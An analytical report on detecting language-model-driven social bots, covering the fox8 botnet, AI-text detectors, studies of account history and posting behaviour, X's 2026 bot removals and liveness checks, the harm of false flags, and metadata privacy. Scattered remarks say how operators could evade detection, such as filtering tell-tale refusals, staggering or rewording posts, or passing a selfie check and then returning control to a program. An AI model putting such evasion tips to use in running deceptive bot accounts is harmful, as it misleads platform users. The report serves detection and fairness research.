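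On average, a fox8 account had 74 followers, followed 140 accounts and had tweeted 150 times. The accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency. Many posted stolen selfies, and they followed, retweeted and replied to one another. About 26% of their tweets were original posts, 36% were replies and 38% were retweets. This mix was similar from bot to bot, whereas people's habits varied widely. Yang and Menczer suspected that one program chose each account's next action at random, with fixed probabilities, which would give every account a different sequence of actions but a similar mix.

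Most of the accounts were more than seven years old, although the three websites were registered only in February 2023. The operator may have bought or stolen the accounts, but the study did not establish where they came from.

The search could find only careless operators. The people running this network could have hidden all of it from the search with a simple filter that blocked the stock phrase, or by using a model that doesn't produce such refusals.

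### Botometer and the AI-text detectors of 2023

Botometer, which both researchers had helped to develop, detected almost none of the fox8 bots at a threshold of 2.5 on its 0-to-5 scale, whether using the overall score or any sub-score. Its developers had trained it before ChatGPT existed, and each fox8 account looked ordinary when examined alone.

The researchers then tried GPTZero and a classifier from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Both programs estimate whether a language model wrote a text, but they were designed for texts longer than tweets, so the researchers first joined each bot's tweets together. Nearly all the joined texts scored as human. The researchers then scored tweets and sentences separately. GPTZero still gave scores near zero, even to the refusals. OpenAI's classifier gave the refusals high scores, but its scores for the bots' other tweets ranged from 0 to 100.

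Averaging OpenAI's scores over all of an account's tweets worked better. The researchers compared the bots with 1,140 people from four datasets of tweets written years before ChatGPT. The bots averaged 57.7 and the people 48.6. A cut-off of 52.7 gave the best F1 score, 0.84.

The study does not report what share of human accounts this cut-off wrongly flagged as bots. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, the study's averages and standard deviations imply about a third. The same assumption gives a recall of about 97% and reproduces the F1 score of 0.84.

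The researchers confirmed the problem by applying the cut-off to 1,986 random accounts that had tweeted in May 2023. It flagged 815 of them, or 41%. They examined the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that seemed suspicious. Many had just one or two very short tweets, and the texts "Thank you" and "amen" each scored above 60.

### Text detectors trained on imitations

By 2026, text detectors could identify the fox8 accounts much more reliably. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on language-model imitations of real people. They started with 73,521 messages by 6,326 Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages. For each message, they gave a language model a description of its author and the conversation so far, and asked it to write the author's reply at about the same length.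 In half of the runs, they also gave the model five similar conversations the author had taken part in. Each real message and its imitations reply to the same conversation, so a classifier can't separate them by topic alone.

The researchers tested the classifiers on fox8 without training on any of its tweets. The table compares one of them with other methods:

| Detector | AUC for single messages | AUC for whole accounts |
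|---|---|---|
| Binoculars, which needs no training | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| OSM-Det, trained on other AI-written text | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Hand-chosen language features, trained on the imitations | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| mBERT, a neural language model, trained on the imitations | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Even the best detector is often wrong about a single message. An account's score is the average over all its messages, so many of these errors cancel out. With 20 messages per account, mBERT's AUC was already about 0.97. If each message added independent evidence and the scores followed bell curves, 20 messages would give more than 0.99. The shortfall probably arises because some people consistently write like a language model, and reading more of their messages does not correct the error.

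These results are good evidence that wording can still reveal bots of this kind. The classifiers were not trained on fox8, so they could not have learned that its human tweets were older than its bot tweets. But Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that fox8 was collected before AI writing reached its current quality and includes only bots that revealed themselves. Their detectors may do much worse on today's bots.

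In their own newer data, detection was harder when the larger of two models wrote the imitations and when the model had the author's earlier conversations. Their best classifier had an AUC of 0.978 on single messages from the smaller model and 0.961 on messages from the larger one. Its AUC was 0.986 on imitations written without the earlier conversations and 0.953 on those written with them. These losses are small, but the classifier had trained on text from the same two models, and an operator can use a different one.

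The AUC also rose with message length, from 0.920 for messages under 50 characters to 0.990 for those over 150. Such a detector has little text to analyze when an account mostly retweets or posts two-word replies.

An AI-text detector estimates whether a language model wrote a text, which is slightly different from whether a program runs the account. It may give a high score to a person who asks a chatbot to polish every post and a low score to a program that reposts sentences by real people. The researchers advise against banning accounts based on these scores without human review.

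### What TRACE-Bot measures

The fox8 accounts are also one of the two test sets for *TRACE-Bot*, a detector that researchers at Sichuan University and Peking University described in April 2026. It combines three kinds of data about each account:

- **Profile data:** the name, biography, creation date, follower and tweet counts, verification and account settings.
- **Action sequences:** the order of original tweets, retweets and replies.
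- **AI-text scores:** estimates from two existing programs, Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR, of how likely it is that a language model wrote each tweet.

A text channel processes the written parts of the profile, but not the tweets, with GPT-2, an early language model. A behavior channel, a small neural network, takes the numerical inputs, which are the rest of the profile data, two measurements of the action sequence, and the averages and other statistics of the AI-text scores. A final network combines the two channels and labels the account.

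To measure the action sequence, the program writes one letter per tweet, as digital DNA does, and compresses the result with zlib, a common compression program. It records the compressed length and the ratio of that length to the original. A low ratio indicates repetition. If an account has posted 200 tweets, all original, its sequence is the same letter 200 times, and zlib can reduce it to about a dozen characters, for a ratio of 0.06. If another account picks among the three actions at random for 200 tweets, no program could compress its sequence below about 40 characters on average, for a ratio of 0.20.

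The compressed length is harder to interpret because it also depends on how many of an account's tweets the dataset contains. In the fox8 data, people have about 191 recorded tweets each and bots about 131, so a short compressed sequence may only mean that few of the account's tweets were recorded.

*TRACE-Bot* describes these sequences as capturing activity rhythms, but like those of digital DNA, they contain no times.

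### What removing each part of TRACE-Bot did

The detector classified 98.46% of accounts correctly on fox8 and 97.50% on a second dataset, BotSim-24. *BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) built this dataset from 1,907 real Reddit users and 1,000 bots that ran on the language model GPT-4o-mini in a simulated copy of six Reddit news forums. The bots never posted on Reddit or Twitter, and their creators gave them human-like posting frequencies and ratios of posts to comments. *TRACE-Bot* lists 1,000 people and 1,906 bots for this dataset, so its table seems to have the two groups' sizes swapped.

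The researchers retrained the detector with different parts of the data missing:

| Data used | Accuracy on fox8 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 98.46% | 97.50% |
| Without profile data | 92.76% | 78.25% |
| Without action sequences | 97.37% | 94.24% |
| Without AI-text scores | 98.03% | 98.45% |
| Profile data only | 98.46% | 99.00% |
| Action sequences only | 88.16% | 55.00% |
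| AI-text scores only | 82.24% | 79.50% |

Profile data alone did as well as the full detector on fox8 and better on BotSim-24. Adding the tweets' AI-text scores and the action sequences therefore did not improve overall accuracy in these tests, although the paper attributes the detector's success to combining text and behavior.

In another test, the researchers removed one whole channel at a time. On fox8, accuracy fell to 95.61% without the text channel and to 91.89% without the behavior channel. These drops may not show that both writing and posting behavior are necessary, because each channel also includes profile data. The text channel includes GPT-2's analysis of names and biographies, and the behavior channel includes follower counts and the account's age.

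Of the two weaker signals, action sequences did better on fox8 and AI-text scores did better on BotSim-24. Action sequences were barely better than guessing on BotSim-24. The test set there was apparently half bots, since methods that flagged nearly every account scored 50%. An operator who copies human habits can evidently remove most of the signal from the order of actions.

Much of the success of profile data may come from how researchers assembled the two datasets. The fox8 bots came from one operator and often mentioned cryptocurrency in their biographies, while the people came from datasets several years older. The profile data also include each user's time zone and language settings, which Twitter stopped supplying in 2018 and 2019 respectively. If some of the human records still contain these settings, a detector could use the blank fields to tell bots recorded in 2023 from people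 recorded earlier, regardless of how the accounts behaved.

A language model wrote all the bots' user names and descriptions in BotSim-24, so GPT-2 may have learned to recognize that model's style. Qiao and colleagues got only 75.7% accuracy from a random forest that used numerical profile data. The much higher 99.00% probably depends on the written parts of the profile, which an operator could change by using another model or copying real biographies.

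### Actions, pauses and types of content on fox8

*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026), another study of fox8, measured how accounts change from one session to the next. It recorded each account's activity in two strings. The action string has symbols for posts, retweets, replies and pauses. The content string shows whether each post contains text, links, hashtags, mentions or media, but not its wording.

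The researchers cut the strings into segments, for example at every pause of more than an hour, and measured the distance between successive segments. One of their measures is

cosine distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a and b list how often each symbol occurs in the two segments. In a simplified case, someone makes three posts and one reply in the morning, and one post and three replies in the evening. Then a is (3, 1), b is (1, 3), and the distance is 1 − 6/10, or 0.4. Two segments with the same mix have a distance of 0. For each account, the researchers recorded how often small, medium and large distances occurred in each string, and a classifier compared these records.

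The fox8 bots changed their actions about as much as people did, with most distances between 0.1 and 0.3. They differed more from people in content, because they switched between kinds of posts more abruptly. For this botnet, content was a better clue than the pattern of actions and pauses. This does not show whether wording or timing is the better clue, because the content string ignores wording and the action string mixes pauses with types of action.

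A classifier that used both strings had an F1 score of 0.94. The researchers compared it with three methods that look for coordination between accounts. They also ran all four on 32 influence campaigns, many of them linked to states, where the ordinary accounts used for comparison had discussed similar topics in the same periods:

| Method | F1 on fox8 | Average F1 on 32 campaigns |
|---|---|---|
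| Change in actions and content | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Same retweets | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Same hashtags | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Synchronized activity | 0.99 | 0.76 |

The two scores of 0.99 are the highest for any activity signal on these bots, but the comparison was too easy because the bots tweeted in 2023 and the people had tweeted years earlier. Someone tweeting in 2017 could not have posted in sync with a bot in 2023 or retweeted a post from 2023. Ariyarathne and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups' timelines differed noticeably. The much lower scores on the campaigns, where the periods matched, are a better guide to the two methods' general performance, although those campaigns did not necessarily use language models.

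An operator can also avoid synchronized posting. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) added language-model campaigns to real Telegram data and found that detectors of identical text and synchronized posting failed once the campaigns reworded or staggered their messages.

A fair test would compare how well wording and the gaps between posts distinguish language-model bots from people, using accounts recorded in the same months. None of these studies does this. The fox8 data are poorly suited to such a test because any measure that depends on the date will separate the bots from the people.

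### Account history against content: Katyal's experiment

Katyal (June 2026) argues in *Account-history features for social bot detection* that detectors should rely mainly on account history because language models can rewrite text but cannot make an account older. The study uses data from 2017 and 2018 on 2,432 Twitter accounts, which other people had labeled by hand as human (1,387) or bot (1,045).

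Katyal divided the features into two sets. The account-history set has 24, including account age, follower counts, posts per day and verification. It also includes some that have little to do with history, such as the number of digits in the user name and whether the account has a biography. An operator can choose these last features freely when opening an account.

The content set has 12 features, taken from the biography and a single tweet. They are counts of characters, words, links, hashtags, mentions and exclamation marks, and the share of capital letters. None measures which words an account uses, whether it repeats itself or how its tweets differ.

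Katyal trained random forests on each set and on both together. The AUCs come from cross-validation, and the error rates from a separate test on 416 people and 314 bots:

| Features | AUC | People wrongly flagged | Bots missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.830 | 13.0% | 32.2% |
| Account history | 0.977 | 3.4% | 11.8% |
| Both | 0.981 | 2.2% | 10.2% |

Account history did far better than this limited version of content, and adding content to it raised the AUC by only 0.0035. The difference was statistically significant in Katyal's own test (p = 0.008), although Katyal calls the combined result "statistically indistinguishable" from account history alone. Adding content also reduced the number of people wrongly flagged from 14 to 9.

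If 5% of a platform's accounts were bots, then at these error rates about 58% of the accounts flagged by their history would be bots, compared with 22% of those flagged by their content.

Account history also worked on accounts that had posted little. In the quarter of test accounts with the fewest tweets, its AUC was 0.957, compared with 0.782 for content. This is an advantage over wording and timing, which need a record of posts to separate bots from humans.

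### Age and posts per day

Katyal measured how far apart bots and people were on each feature with Cohen's d:

d = (average for bots − average for humans) / typical standard deviation

A negative value means that bots have the lower average. A difference of 0.8 or more in either direction usually counts as large.

| Feature | Humans | Bots | Typical standard deviation | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account age | 2,420 days | 1,429 days | 641 days | −1.55 |
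| Posts per day | 4.8 | 25.7 | 101 | 0.21 |
| Verified | 46% | 1% | 36 points | −1.27 |

Bot accounts were on average 991 days (about 2.7 years) younger than human accounts. If account ages in both groups followed bell curves, a random bot account would be younger than a random human account about 86% of the time.

Bots posted more than five times as often as people on average, but Cohen's d for posts per day is small because a few accounts posted at extreme rates, which made the standard deviation very large. Cohen's d summarizes such skewed data poorly, and Katyal notes that a logarithmic scale separates the groups more clearly. Posts per day is also averaged over an account's lifetime, which hides bursts and long silences. The low d is therefore weak evidence about how useful posting frequency would be when measured over a particular week.

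Account age was the most important single feature in the combined classifier, but the classifier did almost as well without it. When Katyal removed five features, apparently account age and the four daily rates calculated from it, the AUC fell only from 0.981 to 0.971. Follower counts, verification and the other profile data were almost enough on their own.

The main weakness of the experiment is that many of its human accounts were unusually prominent. Nearly half were verified at a time when Twitter gave the badge mostly to well-known people and organizations. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the humans had about 9,800 followers and the bots about 175. A classifier trained on these accounts may have learned to separate celebrities from everyone else. Hays and colleagues found this kind of sampling bias in other datasets. An ordinary person with 200 followers and no badge resembles the bots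 more than the humans on both features, so the true rate of mistaken flags could be well above 3.4%.

The badge has also lost much of its meaning because X began selling verification in late 2022. Katyal acknowledges this but had no recent labeled data to measure the effect. The only check on other accounts used 100 from TwiBot-20 without labels. The classifier scored 16 of them above 0.5, but we can't tell from this how many were bots.

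### Altering the text but not the history

Katyal then simulated an operator who uses a language model to disguise a bot's tweets. The simulation used a program instead of a language model. The program limited links, hashtags and mentions to typical human levels, changed long words in capitals to normal case, and removed repeated exclamation and question marks. For example, it might turn "MASSIVE DISCOUNT!!! #deal #sale #crypto" into "Massive discount! #deal". It left biographies unchanged.

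When the program altered every bot tweet in the test set, the content classifier's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785. Katyal considers this a lower bound on the drop, since a language model could also change vocabulary and phrasing. But the classifier does not use vocabulary, so better phrasing would affect it only by changing the counts.

In a harsher test, Katyal left the text unchanged and replaced the bots' content measurements with values drawn from the human accounts. The AUC for content fell to 0.466, which Katyal describes as well below chance. The result is better described as guessing, because random variation in a test set of this size could easily produce a value that far from 0.5. Guessing was to be expected, since the test gave bots and people the same range of values on every content feature.

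The AUC for account history stayed at 0.981 in both tests. It could not have changed, because Katyal altered only text or content measurements, and none of the history features depend on them. Replacing the bots' account ages, follower counts and badges with human values would instead have lowered the AUC for account history to about 0.5 and left the AUC for content at 0.842.

The tests therefore show that these content features are easy to disguise, but not that account history is hard to disguise. That depends on how much it costs to buy an old account with real followers, or how hard it is to steal one, which Katyal discusses but did not measure. Katyal suggests looking for sudden changes in such accounts' activity over time, but the study used only one snapshot of each account and no post timestamps.

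The classifiers that Trokhymovych and colleagues trained on imitations use the words themselves, and they identified the fox8 accounts with an AUC of up to 0.99, so the experiment doesn't show that wording as a whole has stopped working. Even when a language model removes extra hashtags, its text still has distinctive phrasing.

### Age and posting volume in newer accounts

Katyal writes that no public dataset of confirmed language-model bots with manual labels exists, but the fox8 data have been public since 2023. They give reasons to doubt that account age will remain useful for detecting bots. Most fox8 accounts were over seven years old, which is older than the average human account in Katyal's data. Their lifetime posting rate would not have identified them either, since 150 tweets in seven years is about one every 17 days. However, their follower counts were small and close to those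 of Katyal's bots, so a classifier based on profile data might have flagged them, along with many ordinary people.

*Impression Zombies* (2026), a study of X accounts that apparently post in bulk to earn advertising money, found nearly the reverse of Katyal's pattern. Age was a weak clue, since 25% of these accounts were less than 500 days old, compared with about 18% of general users. Posting volume was a much stronger clue, since 72% of the accounts had posted more than 10,000 times, compared with 41% of general users. Among accounts less than 500 days old, the figures were about 60% and 11%. An account that reaches 10,000 posts in that time averages at least 20 a day.

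The study did not establish that these accounts wrote with language models, or that programs ran all of them. But it suggests why no single feature of account history stays reliable. X began to share advertising revenue with users in July 2023, so an operator who wants that money has a reason to post as much as possible. The fox8 operator, by contrast, could spread the promotion of three websites across 1,140 quiet accounts, so none needed to post at a suspicious rate.

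## Mistaken flags and checks on users: X's measures of 2026

In 2026, X flagged and removed accounts on a large scale and gave few details about how it chose them. A person whom X mistakes for a bot may lose access to their account, whereas the same mistake in a research study only makes an estimate slightly wrong.

### Removals and checks from February to October

Cubbins (2026), a technology journalist, traces the campaign back to February, when X began to block automated spam replies sent through its API. In March, users reported a wave of bans for "inauthentic" behavior, and in April some creators lost thousands of followers when X removed bots. In May, long-standing and very active users complained that they could not post or reply. They got an error message that their request "looks like it might be automated" and that they should try again later. People had discussed the same message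 online more than a decade earlier, but Cubbins thought it now affected more users than ever. Cubbins based this on a handful of complaints on Reddit and X, too few to tell how many people had the problem.

In July, X removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to reply automatically. *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (The News International, 2026) reports that Nikita Bier, then head of product, objected to the use of AI to engage with people "without a human in the loop". *X Is Fighting AI Bots, but Real Users Are Getting Caught Too* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that most of the accounts were meant to attract a bigger audience and had no political message. In cryptocurrency discussions on X, accounts had posted bland replies under popular posts to earn tokens, and this activity fell sharply after the removals. The drop suggests that X caught many of the accounts it was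 targeting, but it does not show how many people X removed with them.

In August, X said it had found a "bot farm" of about 200,000 accounts. Some 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy, claiming for example that data centers were raising household electricity prices. According to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, X suspected a Chinese operation but did not explain the link to China, say what the other accounts were doing or give figures for their reach. X said it had suspended the accounts that broke its rules, which may not have been all 200,000. By early September, it said it had removed more than 1.7 million bot accounts since January.

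The liveness checks followed in October. X may now ask users to prove they are human if its systems flag their accounts for "unusual or automated-looking activity" (quoted in MediaPost, *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness*, 2026). Users can record a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint recognition. X also planned to let them wave a hand in front of the camera, according to *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026).

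Challenges of other kinds are much older. Twitter's algorithms challenged 5 to 10 million accounts a week, according to an interview with Yoel Roth, its head of site integrity, that the company published in 2021. The 1.7 million removals of 2026 come to about 49,000 a week. The lower figure doesn't show that X has become less strict, because many challenged accounts pass and stay open.

### What X has disclosed about its signals

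The fullest public list of what X looks for is X's *Authenticity* (2025), the policy under which it suspends bots. The policy describes forbidden conduct, and most of it corresponds to signals that researchers have used:

| Kind of signal | Examples of what the policy forbids |
|---|---|
| Text | Nearly identical posts, unrelated hashtags, links without comment |
| Frequency | Bulk unsolicited replies, following many unrelated accounts in a short time |
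| Sequence of actions | Following and then unfollowing, posting and deleting the same content repeatedly |
| Profile and account history | Stolen or AI-generated photos used to deceive, bought or sold accounts |

The policy gives no thresholds, such as how many replies an hour count as "high-volume". It also doesn't mention regular gaps between posts or activity around the clock, though X may measure both. It does list "suspicious levels of activity", which sounds like a measure of frequency, as something that can lead to a challenge.

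In its *California Terms of Service Report* for the last quarter of 2023, X said that it used rules of thumb and machine learning to flag content that broke its rules, including models that process text and images. Human reviewers checked some of the flagged content, and X acted on the rest automatically. The report covers every kind of rule-breaking content, so it doesn't show how X weighs wording against timing when it looks for bots.

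X tells flagged users little about why it flagged them. The news site PiunikaWeb describes notices that cite "indiscriminate following" or aggressive reposting and liking, without naming any action the account took. Some recipients said they barely posted and used X mainly for bookmarks and likes. If they are right, limits on posting frequency can't explain their suspensions.

X has a reason to keep some details of its bot detection secret. *The Devil's Triangle*, by Thieltges, Schmidt and Hegelich, describes a trade-off between accuracy, transparency and robustness in bot detection. If X announced that it flags accounts at 60 replies an hour, operators would set their bots to 59. Secrecy matters less for account age, which is harder to change. Publishing what share of flagged accounts turned out to belong to people, or how many appeals succeeded, would not help operators. Press coverage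 of the 2026 removals contains neither figure.

### How many flags would be right

Error rates from research can give a rough idea of what X's flags might cost. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 accounts are bots. This share of 5% is about what Twitter used to report for its own platform. Katyal's account-history classifier, tested on labeled accounts from 2017 and 2018, missed 11.8% of bots and wrongly flagged 3.4% of people. At those rates:

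bots flagged = 500 × (1 − 0.118) = 441

people flagged = 9,500 × 0.034 = 323

share of flags that are right = 441 / (441 + 323) = 58%

The same calculation for Katyal's text classifier, with rates of 32.2% and 13.0%, and for the classifier that used both kinds of feature gives:

| Features | Bots flagged | People flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account history | 441 | 323 | 58% |
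| Text | 339 | 1,235 | 22% |
| Both | 449 | 209 | 68% |

If only 1% of the accounts were bots, 21% of the account-history flags would be right. At 15%, the figure would be 82%.

These numbers are uncertain even before anyone applies them to X. The 3.4% comes from 14 mistakes among 416 people, and a sample of that size is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 5.6%. If 5% of accounts are bots, between 190 and 530 people would be flagged by mistake, and between 45% and 70% of flags would be correct. Ordinary users would probably be flagged by mistake more often than Katyal's human accounts, many of which are prominent, while a text classifier that used more than simple counts would make fewer mistakes. The table doesn't cover detectors based on the gaps between posts.

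How often a classifier is right depends heavily on the share of bots, as a case from 2026 shows. Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, got 59 replies to a post and found that X had hidden 34 of them as suspected spam. According to Ngugi, Bier looked into it and said that 95% of the hidden replies came from language-model bots, which is about 32 replies from bots and 2 from people. Bots therefore wrote at least 54% of all the replies. At that share, even Katyal's account-history classifier would be right about 97% of the time.

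The 95% also looks less impressive when the mistakes are counted as a share of human replies. If all 25 visible replies came from people, X hid 2 of 27 human replies, or about 7%. One post is too small a sample to estimate an error rate, and the 95% is Bier's own estimate.

### People whose activity looks automated

Heavy posters are the most obvious group at risk of being mistakenly flagged. Roth's team at Twitter investigated accounts that liked hundreds of tweets a day and found real people who liked every tweet they enjoyed. Others were very active because they were homebound or worked in social media. The users who complained in May 2026 also tended to be very active, according to Cubbins.

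A detector that measures how activity is spread over the day can mistake a shift worker for a bot. Suppose a nurse posts between 7:00 and 22:00 in weeks with day shifts and between 15:00 and 6:00 in weeks with night shifts. Over a month, the account is active in 23 of the 24 clock hours, like a bot that posts around the clock. The nurse still has a nine-hour break on any ordinary day, so a detector that measures the longest gap in each day would classify the account correctly.

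Scheduling tools can make a person's account look like a bot. A shop owner who schedules posts for 9:00, 13:00 and 17:00 leaves the same intervals between them every day. An entropy measure would correctly detect automation, but if a platform took this as proof of a bot, it would punish the owner for scheduling posts.

New users have little history to show that they aren't bots. Unlike heavy posters, who can slow down after a warning, they can only wait for their accounts to get older. Roth added that Twitter itself made many of them look suspicious by assigning user names made of a first name and a string of digits. The system could only produce Roman letters and numbers, so people who entered a name in Arabic, Hebrew or Chinese could get what looked like a random code.

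Normal activity also varies between countries. In *FATe of Bots*, a study of fairness, accountability and transparency in bot detection, Ng, Pan and colleagues (2026) point to differences in how often people post and whether they share devices. Two sisters who use one account from the same phone, for example, could easily post for more hours a day than one person would. The researchers argue that detectors trained on Western habits will misjudge such users, but they did not measure how often this happens.

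### People whose writing looks automated

A text detector may mistake people who write in a second language for bots, because they tend to use fewer different words and to reuse phrases they know are correct. It may also flag people who have a chatbot correct their posts. Bier's test of whether a human is in the loop would clear both groups, but the wording of a reply alone doesn't show whether anyone read it before it was posted.

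X's policy bans repeated posting of identical text, known as "copypasta", but allows people to coordinate authentically in support of a cause. A supporter who pastes a campaign's message under ten posts arguably does both. The text is the same whether a person or a program pasted it, so X would need other evidence to tell the two apart.

Ng and colleagues found that BotBuster, a multilingual bot detector, misclassified accounts that tweeted mainly in languages other than English more than twice as often as accounts that wrote at least 80% of their tweets in English. Across nine labeled Twitter datasets, its average accuracy was 96.9% for the first group and 98.7% for the second.

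The true difference is probably a little smaller. The rows for RTbust and the accounts tweeting about stocks contain the same accuracy figures, 98.8% and 92.9%, and the same percentage of non-English users. In the RTbust row, the two groups add up to only 68.5% of users, so somebody seems to have copied figures from the other row by mistake. Without RTbust, the difference falls from 1.8 percentage points to about 1.25.

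Both accuracy figures are also suspiciously high. BotBuster correctly classified 99.2% of the English-language accounts that Botometer users had reported as misclassified, although such accounts are very hard for other detectors. It may have been trained on some of the same accounts, in which case it would do worse on new ones in any language. Accuracy combines both kinds of error, so the lower figure for other languages could mean that BotBuster flagged more people as bots or that it missed more bots.

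The likely cause is the training data. Of the 51 detectors that Ng and colleagues surveyed, 43 used mainly English posts. Their comparison doesn't cover people who write English as a second language, so the risk to that group is plausible, but they didn't measure it.

### What each response costs a person

Whether 323 mistaken flags are acceptable depends on what happens next. X can choose among several responses, listed here roughly from the lightest to the heaviest:

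| Response | What a wrongly flagged person loses | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Some readers' trust | A correction by the platform |
| Reduced reach | Part of the audience | A correction by the platform |
| Posting limit | The ability to post or reply for a while | Waiting |
| Challenge | A few minutes, and possibly a phone number or face scan | Passing the check |
| Suspension | The account and its contacts | A successful appeal |

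A label leaves the account working, but a wrong one gives other users an excuse to ignore the account's owner. Roth once arranged to receive a daily sample of tweets in which one user dismissed another with some version of "Whatever, bot". He checked the accused accounts one by one for several weeks and found no bots. An official label would make such an accusation much harder to dispel.

Reduced reach looks mild and can last a long time, because a user who gets fewer replies may not suspect that a detector has flagged their account. X's policy allows it to leave posts out of search results and recommended timelines, or to rank replies lower. Ng and colleagues quote a paying X user who blocked bots on sight, then learned that X had restricted their own account's reach and did not know how to get the restriction lifted.

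Posting limits are at least visible to the users they affect. The error message of May 2026 included an instruction to try again later, but no time and no way for users to show that they were human.

A challenge is a useful second test. Suppose that X sent a liveness check to all 764 accounts flagged by their history, that 98% of the people passed, and that operators got 20% of the bots through. X would then lock 353 bots and about 6 people, so 98% of the locked accounts would be bots. With the text classifier's flags, it would lock 271 bots and about 25 people, but 1,235 people would have had to take the check. These pass rates are invented, but they show how a challenge can make a poor detector tolerable: most people flagged by mistake would lose time and give X extra data about their faces, but keep their accounts.

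The check confirms that a living person is present but not that this person writes the posts, so an operator can wave at the camera and then hand the account back to a program. Some genuine users will also fail it. *Facial Differences and Biometric Identity Check Barriers* (Che, 2026) cites a survey by Face Equality International of adults with facial differences. Of those who had tried passport e-gates, 58% said that the gates worked only sometimes, occasionally or never. Che also reports that one commercial liveness product rejected 0.14% of genuine users in a laboratory, but its certificate gives no separate result for people with facial differences. A low average can include a high failure rate in a small group. In 2025, India's Supreme Court ordered alternatives to checks that require blinking. X's planned hand wave may help some of these users, though anyone without a working camera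 would still need another way to pass.

Suspension harms wrongly flagged users the most. PiunikaWeb (2026) collected reports from people who got their accounts back only after repeated appeals, in some cases after about two weeks. X first told several of them that it could not restore their accounts. Others said X denied their appeals within seconds, which suggests that no person had reviewed the appeals. Wrongly suspended users can't simply open a new account, because X treats that as an attempt to evade the ban and may suspend other accounts it believes they run.

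If the 323 people in the example each took a two-minute liveness check, the checks would take about 11 hours in total. Two-week suspensions would lock them out of their accounts for a combined 12 years. A platform could reasonably send a challenge based on flags that are right 58% of the time, but it would need much better evidence to suspend anyone.

Ng and colleagues also studied how people described such mistakes on Reddit. In May 2024, they searched the forums about Instagram, Facebook and Twitter for the phrase "I'm a bot" and read the top 20 threads in each. Of the 60 threads, 41 were relevant and 30 mentioned a consequence. In 17 of these, the user could not log in or had lost access to the account, while 6 described limits on posting. Only nine mentioned an appeal. Five of these users had found no way to make one, and four had received no answer. One person had been waiting seven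 months for Facebook to reply.

None of the nine reported a successful appeal, but people whose accounts come back quickly have little reason to ask strangers for help, so successful appeals may be missing from the threads. The threads are useful for learning what can go wrong, but less so for estimating how often it does.

### Bots that X permits

A declared bot poses a different problem, because a detector that flags it as automated is correct, yet X's developer guidelines permit labeled accounts such as weather bots. For apps that interact with users, X also asks whether the user requested the interaction and can easily opt out. Ng and colleagues complain that platforms mostly list what bots must not do and seldom say what they may do. That criticism fits X's *Authenticity* policy, but it fits the developer guidelines less well, because they go through permitted cases one by one.

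Removing a useful bot also harms its readers. Ng and colleagues give the example of a government account that publishes malaria case counts. Its regular schedule and repeated wording would look suspicious to almost any detector, and no person is present to appear on camera when it posts.

X could avoid most such mistakes by not counting regular timing or template text against accounts that carry the automation label. It could also send any liveness check to the person whose account the bot must link to. Coverage of the October checks doesn't say whether X does either. The limits on unsolicited replies and duplicate accounts would still have to apply to labeled accounts, since spammers would quickly adopt a label that exempted everything they did.

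X has meanwhile increased the number of permitted bots by letting businesses run chatbot accounts on Grok, the AI model built into the platform. Hutchinson suggests that this may have made the bot problem worse. Fluent automated replies can now come from an approved business account or from a spam network, and X has to tell the two apart by checking who runs the account and whether the recipient asked for a reply.

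## What posts and activity records reveal about a person

To check who runs an account, X has to collect data about people as well as bots. A detector that uses only timestamps protects some privacy because it doesn't need the text of posts, which can reveal a person's opinions. But posting times can still show when a person sleeps, and the profile data attached to each post can single out their account among thousands.

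### Picking one account out of 10,000

In *You Are Your Metadata*, Perez, Musolesi and Stringhini (2018) tested how well metadata alone can identify a Twitter account. They used 14 of the about 144 metadata fields that came with each tweet. Six were the parts of the account's creation time, from year to second. Five were counts of followers, accounts followed, tweets, likes and lists that included the account. The other three were the tweet's time of day, whether the account was verified and whether it had location tagging enabled.

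The program received the metadata of a new tweet and had to identify the account that posted it. It had already processed other tweets from every account in the group, usually about 140 each. The most accurate method for large groups found the earlier tweet with the most similar metadata and chose that tweet's account.

| Metadata used | Correct among 10,000 accounts |
|---|---|
| Full creation time | 99.98% |
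| Day of the month, minute and second of creation | 96.7% |
| Accounts followed, followers and lists | 92.5% |
| Accounts followed and followers | 83.7% |
| Accounts followed | 14.6% |

Random guessing among 10,000 accounts would be right 0.01% of the time. The paper's headline accuracy of 96.7% depends on when accounts were created, not on how people behave. An account's creation time never changes and Twitter attached it to every tweet, so it works like a serial number. Day, minute and second have 31 × 60 × 60 = 111,600 possible combinations. If each of the 10,000 accounts were equally likely to have any of these, a program that guessed among accounts with the same combination would be right about 96% of the time.

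The results for follower and following counts are more informative, because counts change. With only ten tweets per account, these counts identified the account behind 47.6% of tweets among 10,000 accounts and 28.1% among 100,000. But the researchers divided each account's tweets at random between training and testing. An account with 1,204 followers at 10:00 will probably have about 1,204 at 10:20, so the training data often included a tweet from the same account with nearly the same counts as the test tweet. The study doesn't show whether an account's counts in January would identify its tweets in June.

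Perez and colleagues also make an error in describing their data. They report collecting about 151 million tweets and keeping 5.4 million users with more than 200 tweets each, but that many users would have over a billion tweets between them.

Posting time contributed very little. Its entropy was 1.8 bits, equivalent to three or four equally common values, while the follower count had 13.1 bits, equivalent to nearly 9,000. Posts spread evenly over 24 hours would give 4.6 bits, so the researchers had probably grouped the hours into a few parts of the day. They did not use the gaps between posts or an account's daily rhythm. The study is therefore good evidence that account history identifies accounts, but it provides almost no evidence about timing.

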